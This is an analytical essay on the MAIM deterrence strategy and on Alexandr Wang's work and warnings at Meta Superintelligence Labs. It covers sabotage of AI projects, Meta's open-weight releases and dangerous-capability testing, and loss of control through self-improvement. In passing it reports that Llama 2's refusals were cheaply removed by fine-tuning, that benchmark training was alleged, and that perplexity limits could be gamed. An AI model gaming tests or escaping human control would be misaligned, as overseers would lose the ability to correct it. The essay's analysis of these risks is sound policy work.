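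Nuclear deterrence works because retaliation is close to certain. A country under attack can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them, and has enough protected weapons to hit back. Wildeford and Delaney argue that retaliation for an AI-enabled attack would not be as certain. The victim might not know who was responsible, and nobody knows whether the victim could still retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is the wrong test because MAIM relies on prevention, as in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and so doesn't depend on the victim's ability to retaliate. The victim doesn't need to identify the saboteur either, since the risk of losing the project is a deterrent no matter who attacks.

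That answers the point about attribution, but it makes the success of the sabotage all the more important. The evidence on that isn't encouraging for MAIM:

- Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have, according to Abecassis. AI hardware would be harder to disable, because it is spread across many sites and operators.
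- Developers keep saved copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can go back to the last good one.
- In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both down, but he had not seen it stop either. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, isn't sure that sabotage would delay a project by even a few months, or that such a delay would matter much. He expects sabotage to get harder as AIs take over more of the work and the error checking. He also doubts that states would carry it out. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than an AI project on the verge of superintelligence.

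### Could it start a war?

If covert sabotage fails, a state has to give up or do something more dangerous. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, made this point central to their 2025 critique, which warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restates the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, or know for sure when to strike.

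A cyberattack might start a nuclear crisis. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and leave the American project alone.

Good security makes this problem worse. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a rival is less likely to use missiles if its cyberattacks work, so a supporter of MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. If a company does secure its project against hackers and spies, the rival may have to choose between attacking physically and doing nothing. This is in tension with the strategy's other aim of having laboratories keep their models from terrorists.

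Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that without agreed steps and inspections, frightened states would be more likely to attack early or by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly support them, listing preventive war among the risks of racing and suggesting that carefully designed deterrence may be better than racing.

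RAND researchers have since proposed close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on datacenters staying vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to harden and disperse their infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

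The choice between these approaches depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, spread unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would be worth a war. If he is right, his plan is safer and more practical. But if a recursion could turn a six-month lead into a nine-year one, a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep.

### When would the threat be enough?

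Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also raised a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

A short calculation shows when this objection holds. Give stopping a score of 0, success a score of 100, and being sabotaged a score of −c, where c is the extra cost of sabotage compared with stopping. If s is the chance that a rival successfully sabotages the project, racing pays when

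(1 − s) × 100 > s × c

The scores are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on c:

| Extra cost of sabotage (c) | Expected value of racing at s = 0.5 | Expected value of racing at s = 0.9 | Chance of sabotage above which racing doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | +10 | None |
| 10 | +45 | +1 | 91% |
| 50 | +25 | −35 | 67% |

If being sabotaged leaves a state no worse off than stopping, as the RAND critics suggest, the state does better by racing unless the sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage means a loss of 10, a state that expects to be sabotaged nine times out of ten still does slightly better by racing, but with a loss of 50 it does much worse.

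Hendrycks and Khoja's reply implies that c is well above zero. They argue that a state that races anyway has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and convinces its rivals that they are justified in doing more. They add that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because the state may choose a less dangerous method than a recursion. But Abecassis argues that a penalty large enough to outweigh world dominance would probably have to include attacks beyond the AI project. That is a serious problem for MAIM, because attacks severe enough to deter a state could also start a war, and safer sabotage is less likely to work.

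The calculation's most important omission is loss of control. Success is worth 100 only if the winner controls what it has built. If a government thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't, and scores that outcome at −400, finishing the project is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, so the government has no reason to race even if nobody threatens it. Convincing governments that they could lose control might therefore deter them more easily than sabotage would.

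The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe. If a state expects its rival to keep racing and win, stopping might be worth −60, which would make racing, at −35, the better choice.

Delaney has roughly estimated the odds that the whole argument holds, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to end up almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working. All three numbers are personal judgements, and the result would change a lot if any of them were far off. A 25% chance is high enough for governments to plan for MAIM but too low for them to rely on it.

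## What has Wang said and done about superintelligence at Meta?

Wang joined Meta to build superintelligence three months after he helped warn governments against racing to it. On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg moved Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Wang in charge. Its first task was to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models were well ahead of Llama 4. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman.

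In August 2025 Wang divided the lab into four groups, for the largest models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. Two months later he cut about 600 jobs, Axios reported, but spared the small group he leads, which trains the largest models. He told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

### What is "personal superintelligence"?

The lab's stated aim is "personal superintelligence for everyone", which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls grandiose. In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg contrasted this aim with the plans of rivals, who he said wanted to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work and leave everyone else living on its output. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that superintelligence will contribute more through invention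 than automation. He also thinks wide access will keep it safe, because no company or government could then dominate the rest.

If an AI could do everything an accountant does, an accounting firm could use it to replace most of its staff, or an accountant could leave the firm and use the same AI to run a practice that once needed twenty people. The firm would control the AI and keep the income in the first case, and the accountant would in the second.

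Meta can favour the second outcome by selling to individuals, but it can't stop employers from choosing the first. Its plan for personal superintelligence is mostly about who gets AI, and much less about building a different kind of AI. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes a model for coding and operating a computer, skills an employer would also need to automate office work. Dawn Song, Meta's new head of AI research, said in June 2026 that the goal was not to replace humans, but that the next frontier was "economically valuable" agents (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).

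The Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology) points out in *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026) that personal superintelligence needs enormous infrastructure, which favours the largest companies. Under Meta's plan, people could each have their own assistant and still all depend on the company. Zuckerberg's answer includes open models and a safety governance system with independent directors. The open models do more to reduce that dependence, since people can run them without Meta.

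### Was Yann LeCun right about Wang?

Yann LeCun founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. After the reorganisation he reported to Wang, and in November 2025 he announced he was leaving to start a company. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that Wang was young and inexperienced. He said Wang learned fast but had never done research and didn't know what attracts researchers or drives them away.

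LeCun also objected to the lab's focus on language models, which he considers a dead end for superintelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. His company works on "world models", which learn from data such as video to predict what will happen next, so that an AI can compare possible actions before choosing one.

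Meta's later models are good evidence against the complaint about Wang's experience. His team rebuilt Meta's training methods in nine months and released Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta said it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Fortune (2026). *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark scored 42.8% on a hard set of health questions in Meta's tests, ahead of 40.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

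Critics had accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark answers, so its own scores call for some caution. But independent tests also showed Muse Spark closing the gap with the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. By September, Meta was saying that Muse Spark 1.3 had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Wang's inexperience didn't prevent Meta's recovery, but the results don't show how much of it was his doing. He had plenty of help, including researchers hired on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

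The Muse models provide little evidence about whether language models are a dead end, since catching up with other language models doesn't test that. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude is much stronger evidence against LeCun, at least for mathematics. His argument about the physical world could still hold, because a robot can't work entirely in symbols as a mathematician can.

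### Which models has Meta released openly?

From Llama 2 in 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta let anyone download its main models. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were safer because more people could examine them, but in his 2025 letter he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Muse Spark, which came later, was Meta's first frontier model without open weights.

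Meta partly reversed itself in August 2026. It released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg complained at the time about American restrictions that benefit foreign laboratories. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, apparently the larger model it had promised.

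| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | 2023–2025 | Open |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open, with a permissive licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder | Autumn 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open, with commercial limits |

Performance problems delayed Meta's models at least twice. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, after engineers struggled to improve it enough. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed its next model, code-named Avocado and later named Muse Spark, because it trailed rivals in reasoning, coding and writing.

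Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He still expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to be centred in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers that a good thing, since they would be adopting an American model's principles.

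Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion, about 5%, to process each piece of text. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 816 gigabytes. Two of Apple's top desktop computers have 1,024 gigabytes of memory combined, so a determined person can run it at home, where no company can see what they ask or cut off their access.

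### Do Meta's tests cover the most dangerous skills?

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping a model's weights closed if the model could help someone build a weapon, and its main examples are expert virology and cyberattacks. Meta tests for risks in both fields. It says its safety report on the original Muse Spark has chapters on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue are the contacts for a June 2026 report on a later version, Muse Spark Contemplating (Meta, 2026). Both worked on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge that Scale helped create, so at least this part of Wang's earlier safety work carried over to Meta.

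A chapter on biology may not answer the paper's question about virology, because textbook knowledge is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and others published in 2025, measures the ability to give that kind of practical help. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. A high score on such a test would be a much better reason to withhold weights than a high score on general biology.

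For cyberattacks, the June report lists tests of knowledge, attacks by agents, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Meta also brought in an outside company, Irregular, whose *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of separate skills, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and of attacks with several stages. The paper found that Muse Spark had solid basic knowledge.

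Refusals matter much less once the weights are public. Fortune reports that Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark, which is useful while Meta runs the model on its own servers. But in 2023 researchers removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 with further training that cost less than $200. This would cost more for Muse Spark Open, which is far larger, but a company or a government could easily afford it. It is therefore important to know what the model can do without its safeguards. In April 2026 Meta said it had tested Muse Spark both before and after adding protections, which is the right approach.

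Meta said in October that Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and met the release thresholds of its current rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report soon. For an open model, the full report should come before the release, because Meta can't withdraw the weights if outside experts later find a serious mistake in the report.

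### Timelines and work

Wang expected very capable AI soon, even before he joined Meta:

- In January 2025, he told CNBC that artificial general intelligence was two to four years away. By this he meant AI that could use a computer as well as a very capable remote worker.
- In June 2025, he told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that he wanted to wait to have children until brain implants worked, because children who grew up with them would use them far better than adults. In a Y Combinator interview that month, he described a future in which people's work was managing AI agents.
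- In September 2025, he said on the TBPN show that within five years AI would be able to write all the code he had ever written. He advised 13-year-olds to spend all their time "vibe coding", or making software by telling an AI what they want.
- In June 2026, he said that health would set Meta's next models apart, according to The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026).
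- In September 2026, he called alignment, which means getting AI to pursue people's goals reliably and without unwanted side effects, central to Meta's promise of AI for everyone. He also called for a careful pace as capabilities accelerated, according to the Chinese financial outlet 格隆汇 (Gelonghui), in *Meta首席AI官：AI能力加速发展，行业需审慎前行* (2026).

Wang's 2025 forecast of two to four years looks reasonable now, and may have been too cautious for coding. His prediction about work is harder to defend, because a manager must be able to tell good work from bad, and by November 2026 he was warning of progress too fast for people to understand or monitor.

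### "Superintelligence is arriving"

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the prime numbers, and holds that all of the function's important zeros lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below x differs from a smooth estimate by at most roughly the square root of x.

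Wang published his essay on X two days later. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem humans have ever set themselves, and AI has now helped solve it.
2. The hardest problems in most other fields, including AI research, take less raw intelligence. AI still lacks specialist know-how, connections to the right tools, and experiments, but it no longer lacks intelligence.
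3. Models will therefore be able to automate all AI research and improve themselves.
4. It is hard to imagine humans keeping control of "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, or of an AI 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field.

According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Wang dated the change to December 2024, when models began to do very well on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. He wrote that AI had since nearly solved coding and become powerful at cyberattacks and at working as an agent.

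The second step is the weakest. Wang wrote that his professors at MIT had considered other fields easier than the Riemann hypothesis, apart from challenges "such as experimentation, data, and feedback loops", as quoted in IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026). Those challenges are a large exception, because a computer can check a proof, but testing a new training method may require training a large model. If experiments take up half of a project's time, an AI that does all the thinking instantly only makes the project twice as fast. If they take up 80%, the project is only 1.25 times as fast.

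Wang could reply that a better researcher needs fewer experiments, and that researchers can test many ideas on small models first. Both points are true, and they make automating AI research plausible. But the Riemann proof is better evidence of whether AI can come up with the ideas than of how fast it could test them.

His two claims about control also differ. Almost anyone could accept the first, because self-improvement with no constraints is close to a description of lost control. It leaves open whether a laboratory could keep control by checking each new model before using it to build the next. The claim about an AI 1,000 times more capable is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on how carefully anyone built the AI. If Wang believes it, he should also believe that good safety work isn't enough and that developers would have to stop short of that level.

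Wang accused people in the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely. He wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Kanchwala notes that Wang did not say whether Meta was on that path.

The post had more than 8 million views within half a day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it madness and said that elected officials should stop laboratories from giving up human control. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take to get a serious response. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI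 chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

Zuckerberg, Wang's employer, had sounded very different in August. He wrote that he was surprised by how much doom there was in the way AI developers talked, and that he didn't understand why anyone who expected AI to make people largely irrelevant would rush to build it.

### Did Wang name a limit?

Wang answered Favreau the same day. He said the path was not inevitable, that Meta was investing more in safety every day, and that it had "rigorous processes" for each step. As examples of restraint, he said that Meta had delayed Muse by months and that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their compute for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

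The delay is good evidence of restraint only if Meta had a model ready to sell and held it back because it might be dangerous. If Wang meant the delay in early 2026, the New York Times account suggests that the model wasn't good enough yet.

Zuckerberg's call is closer to a limit. If laboratories followed it, none could suddenly turn all its chips over to AIs designing their successors. But it limits only the share of compute used for self-improvement, and total compute is growing fast. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI infrastructure. Suppose a laboratory uses 10% of its compute for self-improvement and its total compute doubles every year. After three years, that 10% is eight times as large, or 80% of the laboratory's original total. If its methods also become ten times as efficient, roughly the gain Meta reported for Muse Spark,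 it can do 80 times as much self-improvement work without breaking the rule. Outsiders would also have trouble checking how a company divides its chips.

In the posts that Lichtenberg and Giella quote, Wang doesn't name any capability that Meta would refuse to build or any test result that would make it stop. Meta's framework has thresholds for releasing models, and its earlier safety reports cover loss of control, so he could have cited a threshold and said what Meta would do if a model crossed it.

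On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, The Next Web reported. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower scores.

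Perplexity is easy to calculate but a poor measure of danger. Two models can predict text equally well while only one has had the further training that makes it good at hacking. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar criticism on December 4, adding that laboratories could easily game the measure. Even so, Altman and Brockman's proposal would make further progress depend on evidence of safety, unlike a rule about shares of compute.
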